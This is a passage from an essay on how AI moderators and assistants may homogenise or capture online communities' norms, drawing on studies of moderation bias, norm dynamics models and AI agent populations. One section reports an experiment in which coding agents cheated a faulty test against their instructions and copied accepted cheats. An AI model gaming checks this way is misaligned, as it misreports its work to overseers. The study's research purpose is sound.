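Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

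The reason is that shared errors depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two forums use different AI moderators, and each wrongly removes 25% of harmless jokes. If the errors were independent, 6.3% of the jokes would disappear from both forums. With a correlation of 0.36 between the errors, the share would be 13%, and at 0.26 it would still be 11%. Reducing each moderator's error rate to 15% would lower the share to 6.8%, even at the higher correlation.

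These tests used questions with a correct answer. But a sneer can be a violation on one forum and acceptable on another, so a model that gives both forums the same ruling is wrong about one of them, even if it is accurate on exams. Homogenization also depends on whether members adopt the mistaken rulings, which none of these studies measured.

### A model of people, assistants and developers

The most detailed mathematical account of such effects is *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are represented as a point *V* in a space with many dimensions. *M* is the assistant's estimate of those values, based on the person's past, and *E* is the point representing the values that would best suit the conditions in which the person's group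 lives.

At each step, four influences change a person's values:

- **Exploration:** a small random change.
- **Social influence:** a pull of strength *s* towards the average values of the person's contacts.
- **AI influence:** a pull of strength *α* towards *M*, the assistant's estimate.
- **Learning:** a pull of strength *u* towards *E*, as the person discovers what works.

Meanwhile, the assistant moves its estimate towards the person's current values at a learning rate *λ*. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user.

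#### What pulls groups together

One of their theorems describes where people end up if each group's *E* stays fixed but differs from the others'. If social influence is very weak, everyone reaches the values that suit their own group. As it becomes very strong, everyone converges on the average of all the groups' best values. The resulting loss, measured as the average squared distance between people's values and those that would suit them, equals the variance between the groups' best values, so it is larger when the groups differ more. For example, if one group would do best at +1 and an equally large group at −1, both end up at 0, and the loss is 1.

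This convergence comes from people copying one another, and it would happen without AI. When conditions stop changing, each assistant's estimate catches up with its user's values, so *M* equals *V* and the assistant no longer shifts those values. The formula for the final values doesn't contain *α*.

AI becomes a cause of convergence in an extension of the model, where developers also train every assistant towards one fixed set of values, *C*. If *c* is the strength of that training, each assistant pulls its user towards *C* with strength *αc*/(*λ* + *c*). For the two groups at +1 and −1, with *C* halfway between them, the first group ends up at

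*u* / (*u* + *αc*/(*λ* + *c*) + 2*s*)

Suppose *u* is 0.05 and *α*, *λ* and *c* are all 0.1. The developers' values alone move the first group from 1 to 0.5. Social influence of 0.05 alone moves it to 0.33, and both together move it to 0.25. The second group moves by the same amount from the other side.

In another extension, the assistants also learn from one another's output. The estimates of two people's assistants can then grow alike even if the two people have never met. If the assistants learn much faster from one another than from their users, neither estimate fits its user well.

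A shared AI moderator is closer to these extensions than to the basic model. A personal assistant learns from one person and tends to keep her as she was, which preserves differences between people. A moderator instead applies the same line to everybody on the forum, and if the developer set that line, it corresponds to *C*.

#### What slows change down

AI does have an effect in the basic model when conditions keep changing. People's values then lag behind *E*, and assistants that remember their users' past values increase the lag. With the default settings (*α* and *λ* both 0.1, *u* 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without AI influence. Values still change as fast as conditions do.

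The rate of change itself falls if *E* depends partly on what people already value, as it does when institutions follow public opinion. Let *κ* be institutional responsiveness, the rate at which institutions move towards the population's average values. In the long run, everything then changes at

outside rate / (1 + (*κ*/*u*)(1 + *α*/*λ*))

where the outside rate is how fast technology and other external forces would change conditions on their own. If *κ* is 0.05 and the other settings are the same as before, the denominator is 1 + 1 × 2, so change runs at one third of the outside rate. Without AI influence (*α* = 0), it would run at one half. People slow their institutions because they take time to adapt, and the assistants slow them further. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

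Faster learning by the assistants removes most of the extra delay. If *λ* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, change runs at 45% of the outside rate, close to the 50% without AI influence. In simulations of a sudden change in conditions, recovery took much longer when assistants had a strong influence (*α* above 0.25) but learned too slowly to keep their estimates current (*λ* below 0.1). A forum could face a similar problem if members deferred to an AI moderator trained mostly on old rulings.

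The version with responsive institutions suits the practice view better, because a forum's members adapt to a standard that their own conduct helps to set. But Tomašev and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so a figure such as one third is an illustration of how the influences combine, not a forecast. They also assume that every user has an assistant and that values change in simple proportion to each influence. The model also treats good and bad changes the same way. If a forum were becoming crueller, members might welcome a moderator that slowed the change.

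### Does AI moderation actually slow norms down?

No field evidence shows that the loop makes norms more alike or slower to change. Communities can become rigid without AI. Wikipedia's policies hardened, but researchers have not traced this to its automated tools. An AI moderator can also change a forum's standard abruptly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models' treatment of sensitive subjects changed over time without documentation. It also found differences among OpenAI's products. The company's moderation tool flagged 2.4% of the responses tested, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

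When a supplier replaces one model with another, the line between acceptable and unacceptable comments could therefore move overnight on every forum it supplies. Users of Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for scoring how toxic a comment is, already face this problem. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool processed 500 million requests a day in 2021 and that its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. Jigsaw is now retiring the tool, so its users will have to find a replacement, which may draw the line elsewhere.

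Sudden changes of this kind don't contradict the DeepMind model, because members may still take years to catch up with a new line.

### Norms that a shared model could erase

How much a shared model could make communities' norms more alike depends on how much those norms differed before. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) trained a separate classifier for each of 100 large Reddit communities, using 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017. They then ran every classifier on comments from all the communities to estimate which comments each community would have removed.

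They found some norms almost everywhere, including those against personal attacks, racism and homophobia. Some groups of communities shared other norms, such as one against comments that only say thanks. A few norms were each specific to a single community. On r/AskScience, for instance, moderators removed comments that used high-school science to explain new discoveries.

A shared model should do the least damage to norms that nearly every community has, and the most to local norms that few developers have heard of. But a study of broad categories can miss differences in where communities draw the line on a shared norm, as the gardening and football forums do.

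Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggested that new moderation tools could borrow data from communities with similar values, which would help a new forum that has too few rulings to train a classifier. But if the forum kept training on the combined data, it would be in the same position as the two forums that ended up with the same line. It would be safer to start with borrowed data and gradually replace it with the forum's own rulings.

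#### Dialects and reclaimed words

The clearest evidence of convergence concerns groups whose speech many models misread in the same way. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned this bias from human labels. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they were told the tweets' probable dialect. Davidson and colleagues found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so a forum could not have avoided it just by choosing a different dataset.

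Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The services tended to flag posts merely for naming a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also wrongly flagged counter-speech, which challenges hateful remarks, and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The researchers examined a sample of the mistakes by hand and attributed between 1% and 7% of them to dialect, depending on the service. That small share doesn't measure how often dialect speakers lose their posts, because the researchers sampled mistakes instead of speakers.

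*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the community ranged from slightly worse than chance to modest (kappa from −0.10 to 0.30). It was lowest for a slur reclaimed by Black speakers, where nearly every system scored below chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers designed it mainly to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

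Suppose Black members of the football forum use a reclaimed word affectionately, and the forum has always accepted it. If the AI moderator removes the word, these members could move to another forum, but a different model there might well remove it too. After a few years, newcomers to both forums might learn that the word is always an insult. The forums would then have lost the distinction their members once understood between friendly and hostile uses.

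Alternatively, members might avoid the word on moderated forums without changing their view of it. The studies show that models make rulings that could start a change in the norm, but none of the studies followed a community to see whether the norm changed.

### Do moderation models disagree enough to preserve differences?

Moderation systems can err in the same direction and still disagree about many posts. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Perspective API wrongly flagged 3.3% of the acceptable comments in one dataset, Amazon's service 7.5%, and Google's 58.4%. Part of that gap depends on the score above which each service treats a comment as hateful, and a forum can adjust that threshold. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed slur stays up depends more on who supplies the platform's moderation system than on the platform's stated policy.

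Even a single model can produce different standards. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) compared versions of the same models that represented different political views. On one hate speech dataset, at least one version disagreed with the others on 41% to 48% of the items, depending on the underlying model. But versions with similar ideologies also disagreed with one another, sometimes almost as much as versions with different ones. For the smallest model tested on that dataset, the average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.71 within an ideology and 0.69 between ideologies. Much of the variation therefore did not faithfully reflect different views.

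Models agree more when they have the same written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that two models applying the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social media platform, usually gave a post the same label (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules.

Communities can lose their original differences even when their models disagree. Suppose the gardening forum, which had the stricter norms, buys a lenient moderator, and the football forum buys a strict one. If members adapt to the rulings, each forum's norm will come to reflect its supplier, and the football forum will become the stricter of the two. Someone who only counted how often the forums disagreed would miss this change and conclude that diversity had survived.

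#### Can each community write its own prompt?

A forum that writes its own policy as a prompt still depends on how the model applies it. Models applying Bluesky's policy made the same decision in 95% to 96% of cases when researchers made the instructions more or less detailed. This stability is useful if the short version already captures the norm, but otherwise it suggests that adding detail may not help much.

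Chance and Chang tested this more directly by giving models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions made four systems more accurate at recognising reclaimed slurs and two less accurate. One of the four, ShieldGemma, improved only because it became more lenient towards all posts, including derogatory ones. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 had fixed output formats that the researchers could not steer in this way.

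The definitions also made the models' explanations more alike. Without them, the models described the reclaimed use of each slur differently, for example calling one "playful" or "affectionately" meant and another counter-speech. With them, the explanations for all three slurs relied on terms from the prompt, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". A forum that wrote its own prompt might therefore get the rulings it wanted, but with reasons that left out what was distinctive about how its members speak. Those reasons matter if moderators later use them to write rules or to explain removals to newcomers.

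### When AI helps people write

AI can also make communities more alike by changing what members post. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite experiments in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, and in which people who wrote with the same kind of model produced more similar texts. In another experiment, stories by people with access to AI ideas were rated more creative individually, but they were also more alike. Liapis and Panagopoulos also cite a study which found that words typical of language models had become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release.

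Models may particularly affect dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models on text in African American English and found that they were more likely to continue it in standard American English than in the dialect. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", was among the strongest triggers for this switch.

The two effects could reinforce each other. If a forum's AI moderator often removes comments in African American English, members who speak it have a reason to let an assistant rewrite their comments. The assistant tends to replace their dialect, so the moderator would receive fewer comments in it and have fewer accepted examples to learn from. No study has tested this whole sequence.

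The gardeners and the football fans could all write in a chatbot's polished style and still disagree about sneers, but AI help with writing can also affect opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a language model that favoured one side of a policy question moved towards that side. If assistants' suggestions also favour one view of which remarks are rude, members could adopt it while drafting their comments, before any moderator sees them.

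### Following a group's own past cases

Case law grounding, a method proposed by Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tries to protect local norms by basing each decision on the group's own earlier ones. It has three steps:

1. Software finds past cases whose text is similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks which of them are precedents for the new case and which don't apply.
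3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the result.

For example, the gardening forum's software might find 15 past comments that resemble a new one, "you people never learn", and a moderator might consider nine of them relevant. If the forum removed most of those nine, it removes the new comment too. The football forum could reach the opposite decision with the same model and prompt, because its past cases differ.

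Chen and Zhang tested the method with five groups on two tasks. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. Two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse rated how toxic posts were. The researchers checked the results against each group's recorded judgments, and compared them with the decisions of people and language models given written guidelines instead of past cases. In four of the five groups, case law grounding improved accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people chose the precedents, and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when a language model did.

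The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The gains there were too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents may have been less useful because the subreddit's moderators tolerate ambiguous posts.

In the four successful groups, precedents helped only when they were binding. People who saw the same past cases but could decide as they liked did no better than people with guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, people who were free to depart from the precedents did 20 points better than those with guidelines.

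These results are the best evidence here that an AI system can follow different groups' standards, but they don't show that it can follow a standard that changes. Chen and Zhang drew the precedents and the test cases at random from the same datasets, so a method that reproduced a group's old judgments would score well even if the group's standards had since changed. The method treats past decisions as reliable, although Chen and Zhang acknowledge that community norms are often fluid.

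Suppose the football forum has ruled on remarks like "you people never learn" 15 times and allowed them every time, but its members now come to find them offensive. If the precedents are binding and nobody can overrule them, the AI moderator will allow the remark in the 16th case too. That ruling adds another precedent for allowing such remarks, even as the members' opinion moves further from the record. The forum still differs from other forums, but only because its rulings can no longer change.

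Courts avoid this problem partly by distinguishing new cases from old ones and partly by overruling precedents they no longer accept. Case law grounding lets a moderator mark a past case as one that doesn't apply, but it doesn't include a way to overrule one. A forum could let members vote to overrule a line of cases, but it would then have to remove or relabel those cases in the log. Otherwise, the software would keep finding the 15 old decisions, and members would need at least 16 new ones before most of the decisions supported the norm they had already chosen.

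## Who could use the loop to take control of a community's norms?

The football forum can change its norm if its members vote to overrule the old cases and someone relabels them in the log, but whoever controls the log could relabel the cases without a vote. Capture is control of a community's norms by an actor whom the community did not authorise and cannot easily remove. Distinguishing capture from ordinary influence and legitimate rule-making requires asking who gained control, how they gained it, and whether the community could undo the change.

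An actor's authority depends on what H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which determine who may change the rules about conduct. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use Hart's distinction to explain why communities can change laws quickly and on purpose but usually can't change unwritten norms that way. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell emphasise reversal. For them, the core of democracy is people's collective capacity to reshape the institutions that classify conduct, or to build new ones.

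| What happens on the forum | Did members authorise it? | Could they undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular persuades most members that "you people never learn" is harmless | She needs no authority, because members decide for themselves | Yes, by changing their minds | Ordinary influence |
| Elected moderators announce that the remark is now acceptable | Yes | Yes, at the next election | Legitimate rule-making |
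| The AI moderator's supplier makes the model more lenient, but the forum can restore the old version | No | Yes | Outside influence |
| The supplier makes the model more lenient, withdraws the old version and keeps the forum's log | No | Only by starting again without the forum's past rulings | Capture, if members adopt the new line |

The loop makes the last question harder to answer, because it can remove members' wish to undo a change. Suppose members regard a comment as an attack if it scores below 0.50 on the civility scale, and the supplier fixes the AI moderator's line at 0.30. "You people never learn" scores 0.45. If members move a fifth of the way towards the moderator's line each month, their own line falls to 0.43 after two months, and they no longer regard the comment as an attack. After a year, their line is at 0.31. If the owners then hold a vote on restoring the old standard,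 most members will see no reason to restore it, and the result will make capture look like consent. A fairer test is whether members could have reversed the change while they still objected to it.

### Platform owners

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme, let users write corrective notes instead, and relax its rules on contested topics. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from central enforcement towards waiting for users to report violations, although AI kept an important role. Meta changed both its written rules and the point at which its systems enforced them. Its rewritten policy on hateful conduct allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta said its automated systems would need more confidence before they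 removed a post.

Users had not authorised these changes, except by accepting Meta's terms of service. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that platforms govern speech without constitutional authorisation or democratic approval, so they must earn legitimacy by giving reasons and letting users take part. Facebook once let users vote on its policies, but the results were binding only if 30% of users voted. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, 88% of them against changes that included abolishing the votes. Turnout was far below the threshold, and Facebook abolished the votes. In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the new changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but the Board could only recommend that Meta study their effects.

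Some communities on Facebook could still protect their own norms. The administrators of a Facebook group can forbid remarks that Meta allows, so they can keep the old standard if Meta relaxes a rule. They can't permit what Meta forbids, so a platform's owner has more power over such groups when it tightens its rules than when it relaxes them. People who post outside groups have no administrators to keep the old standard.

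There is little evidence on whether users' standards changed along with the rules. Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 said that bullying and harassment made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook, up from 0.06% to 0.07% in the previous quarter. Meta also reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. Both figures rely on Meta's own definitions, so a remark that the new policy allows no longer counts as a violation, even if many users still find it hateful.

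In *Make Meta Safe* (2025), the campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed about 7,000 users, and 77% said they felt less safe expressing themselves. People who answer a campaign's survey are not typical users, but their answers suggest that some users kept their old standard, since they objected to content that Meta had stopped removing.

Official rules can change attitudes in other settings. Leibo and colleagues cite a study by Ofosu and colleagues (2019) of same-sex marriage in the United States. States legalised it at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of legalisation from the general trend. They found that anti-gay bias fell faster after a state legalised same-sex marriage itself, but rose in states that had to accept it through a federal ruling. If online communities react in the same way, users may resist a norm that an owner imposes but adopt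 the same norm when they have chosen it.

Meta's changes therefore meet two of the conditions for capture, because users neither authorised them nor had a practical way to reverse them. It remains unclear whether Meta captured users' norms or only changed the rules they have to follow.

Keydar and colleagues identify a less visible source of power. Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. A rule gives most of the power to the people who write it, while a standard leaves more to those who apply it. Facebook's written policy on hate speech had become more rule-like over the years, but language models adapt their decisions to each context, so Keydar and colleagues compare their enforcement to applying a standard. They call the result "rules by the millions", many tiny distinctions that nobody wrote down or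 can fully review. If they are right, whoever trains the model holds some of the power that seems to belong to the people who write the policy.

### Model developers

A developer can reach many communities at once without owning any of them. Jigsaw's Perspective API became the usual way to measure toxicity in both research and moderation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the API. Researchers used it to measure online discussion in 50 of these papers, to filter training text for language models in 29, and to evaluate language models in 61.

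Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, so the model learned a broader standard than the published one. The tool also scored each text without its context, so it would have given "you people never learn" the same score in a quarrel as in joking between old friends.

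Jigsaw could also change the standard without telling most of the people who relied on it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the tool, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models changed, even though the prompts and the models were the same as before.

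Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in the research itself. Researchers used Perspective API's labels to train new classifiers, then scored those classifiers against its output. A classifier that learned the tool's mistakes would score higher for repeating them. When developers also used the tool to filter text for training language models, they removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and of writing by and about LGBT people. A language model could then carry Perspective API's judgments into communities that had never used the tool, and those communities would have no setting to change.

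The tool's influence on forums that used it directly is a weaker case of capture. These forums chose the tool, could decide what score justified a removal, and could stop using it. But they couldn't inspect or edit the definition behind the score, and they can't keep the tool once Jigsaw retires it. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another system. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will be able to compare later tools with it. A forum that switches supplier may still get many of the same rulings, because different models share many errors.

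Developers' choices also shape the judgments of general-purpose models. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports that the social norms models apply can change drastically between versions of the same model family. Earlier and smaller models tended to judge cooperation good and refusal bad, while recent versions more often accepted a refusal to cooperate with someone who had behaved badly. After such an upgrade, an AI moderator might start to excuse sneering at people who habitually sneer at others, even though nobody on the forum had proposed an exception for retaliation.

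Some developers publish the values they want their models to follow. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The document makes it easier to see who holds control and where a forum's own instructions may fail, since they rank below the developer's. But the forum's members have no vote on the boundaries, and they can't tell from a published value how a model will rule on a particular sneer.

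### Governments

Governments can use platforms' moderation systems to change what people may say, through law or informal pressure. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove clearly illegal content, in many cases within 24 hours, and set fines of up to €50 million. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the law moved the burden of moderation from users to platforms, which increasingly used automated systems. Newer laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, impose duties based on the assumption that platforms can measure harmful content.

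Such laws generally don't amount to capture of the country's own norms, because an elected parliament passes them in public, courts can review them, and voters can replace the parliament. The case is different for communities abroad. If a platform applies one country's rule everywhere because that is simpler, people who never voted in that country have to live with a rule they can't repeal.

Informal pressure is harder for a community to notice. In a letter to Congress in August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta in 2021 to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire, but that the decisions had been Meta's own. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court dismissed a case about such pressure because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused them harm. The next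 administration may also have influenced Meta. When a reporter asked Donald Trump in January 2025 whether Meta's new changes were a response to his threats against Zuckerberg, he answered, "Probably." His guess is not evidence of Meta's motives, but users had no way to find out how far either administration had affected the rules.

Automation could make such pressure more effective. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell stress that even formal law depends on the people who carry it out, and that their refusal to follow unlawful orders protects a democracy. A government that wanted thousands of human moderators to remove criticism would need most of them to obey, and some would probably tell a journalist. With an AI moderator, a few engineers could get the same result by changing the prompt or the threshold in an afternoon.

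### Organised minorities

A group that doesn't own an AI moderator can still influence it, for example by coordinating reports, appeals or ratings so that the records the moderator learns from overstate how many people share the group's view. Such a group has the most power where everyone else defers. In the earlier example, a few members who didn't defer fixed the norm for everyone else. A minority of any size would eventually do the same, as long as the others kept deferring and the moderator kept learning from everyone equally. A stubborn 10% would halve the remaining distance between the norm and their line about every seven rounds, and a stubborn 1% about every 69.

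Experiments on conventions usually find instead that a committed minority fails below a threshold size and switches the whole group above it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for this threshold among AI agents. They made populations of 24 or 48 copies of the same language model. In each interaction, two agents each chose a letter, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Every population settled on one letter, even though each agent remembered only its last few interactions and had no information about the wider population.

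The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker convention without any such agents. Populations of each model tended to favour certain letters, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start, and a convention using a favoured letter was harder to overturn.

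A minority's ability to overturn a convention depends as much on its position in the network as on its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour they had copied from four language models. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, a median of 3% of agents could overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions, compared with 16% in random positions and 35% in the least connected ones. An AI moderator that rules on every thread is about as well connected as a participant can be, so whoever controls it starts in the strongest position to change the community's norms.

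Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents formed conventions of their own. They described the game to 14 language models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published research. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models' answers described a game against one opponent, not a population. They add that agents that merely repeated a successful choice would never have adopted a minority's convention. The reply is convincing about minorities, but it can't rule out that training data affected the agents in other ways.

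#### When one accepted violation is enough

The letters were arbitrary, and nobody had forbidden any of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents would break an explicit rule after seeing others break it. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code that tricked the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

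When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The written rule was the same throughout. The agents seem to have treated the check as their classification institution, giving more weight to what it accepted than to the rule's wording.

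Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. When the record stated that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests this is because acceptance seems to act as permission, and even a rejected cheat shows an agent a method that works. Warnings from honest agents helped much more when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it.

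The effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat.

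#### What AI populations show about people

These experiments are direct evidence about communities of AI agents. An organised group that got a few violations accepted might change what such agents do without persuading anyone or altering a written rule. The experiments are much weaker evidence about people. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they did not use their agents as stand-ins for human participants. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology". *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents reacted to the same warning in opposite ways.

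People also care which norm they have. A participant has no reason to prefer one letter to another, but a forum member who has put up with sneers for years won't start to accept them just because 25% of the forum, or a single persistent account, keeps posting them. She can also ask who the newcomers are and why they all arrived in the same week.

Communities of both people and bots are a more realistic concern. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and one bot played a game in which each player could contribute to a common fund. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI system. People's level of cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on what they had been told about the fourth player. Bots might therefore influence a human norm even when everyone knows they are bots, if there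 are enough of them to change the group's behaviour. The game lasted ten rounds, so it can't show whether people would keep the new norm after the bots had left.

### Is an AI moderator easier to capture than a human one?

People can capture communities without any AI. For about a decade, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. They blocked editors who disagreed with them and slanted articles towards nationalist views. Local editors regained control only after the wider Wikimedia community banned a leading administrator in 2020. Governments can capture courts as well. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice found that a disciplinary chamber of Poland's Supreme Court was not protected from influence by the country's legislature and executive.

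An AI moderator could make such control easier to detect. If the forum publishes the moderator's prompt, members can read it and compare it with last month's version, but they have no similar way to inspect a biased administrator's thinking. They can also give the moderator the same 500 comments every week and see whether its rulings change. A human moderator would get tired or recognise the test. Huang adds that language models can give better explanations for removals and make it easier for users to take part in decisions. A member who is told why a comment was removed can dispute that reason.

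These advantages depend on access. The researchers who rescored old prompts with Perspective API found that the standard had changed but couldn't find out why, because Jigsaw hadn't published enough about the model or its annotators. Seeing a prompt helps even less if the change is in the model that processes it. An explanation can also sound reasonable without giving the real cause of the ruling.

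Someone who takes control of a community through an AI moderator also avoids some of the limits that human moderators face. The Croatian administrators had to do their own blocking, and other editors could see who they were. Whoever controls an AI moderator can apply a new policy to every comment at once, and the members may never learn who that is. AI moderation is therefore probably safer than human moderation where members can test the system, keep its log and replace it, and more dangerous where they can't.

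### Model Specification Institutions

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose new bodies to keep this control with the community. A Model Specification Institution would bring together stakeholders, in forms such as citizens' assemblies, expert panels and juries, to write and update a document that sets out the community's norms for AI agents. The institution would then produce authoritative examples of acceptable conduct, and models that score an agent's behaviour against the document.

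The institution would also answer agents' questions while they work. Suppose a local official urges a shop's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The retailers' trade association could run an institution whose document requires members' agents to ignore political pressure. That would settle this case, but not one where an official objects because the supplier insulted a wealthy resident. The agent could send the harder question to a human jury or get a prediction of its decision. Under the proposal, the institution should regularly check such predictions against the decisions of real juries.

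#### Who selects the bodies?

In current efforts to collect public views on AI, the developer usually chooses whom to ask. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want democratic procedures to determine how the institution's members are selected, as the law does for judges and juries. This works best where such procedures already exist, as in a city or a country. In a trade association, the retailers would choose the procedure, although the rulings would also affect suppliers and customers. A forum's members could elect its institution, but only if the owners agreed to follow its rulings.

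Juries and assemblies may not be enough. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that proposals built on randomly selected citizens don't account for power, and that democracy depends on lasting groups with interests of their own, such as parties, unions and churches. One of its examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients and donors' families. The participants took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

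A random jury is hard for an outsider to capture because nobody knows in advance who will sit on it, but the jurors go home after their verdict and can't see whether anyone follows it. A patients' group can watch an algorithm for years, but an organised minority can take over the group. An institution could combine the two by having juries decide cases and giving lasting groups the right to inspect the log, bring cases and demand a new vote on the document.

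Someone also has to build the model that predicts the juries' verdicts. If a commercial developer builds it and only that developer can retrain it, a private company will control classification even though the juries are democratic. To prevent this, the members would need to own the verdicts and be able to take them to another supplier.

#### How often must real juries sit?

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell don't say how often "regularly" is. The answer depends on how fast the community's standard changes and how much error its members will tolerate. Suppose the predictions match real juries in 95% of cases, members will accept a fall to 90%, and changing opinions lower the match rate by one percentage point a month. The predictions would then reach the limit in five months. But a check on 400 randomly chosen cases has a margin of error of about two points, so the juries should sit about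 every three months. With 100 cases, the margin is about four points, and even monthly checks would leave little room for error.

Whoever chooses the cases can also influence the norms. If the supplier sends juries only easy cases, its predictions will look accurate even if they are wrong on the hard ones. Selecting cases at random prevents this. As in an audit of the forum's AI moderator, jurors should decide before they see the prediction, and some cases should be old.

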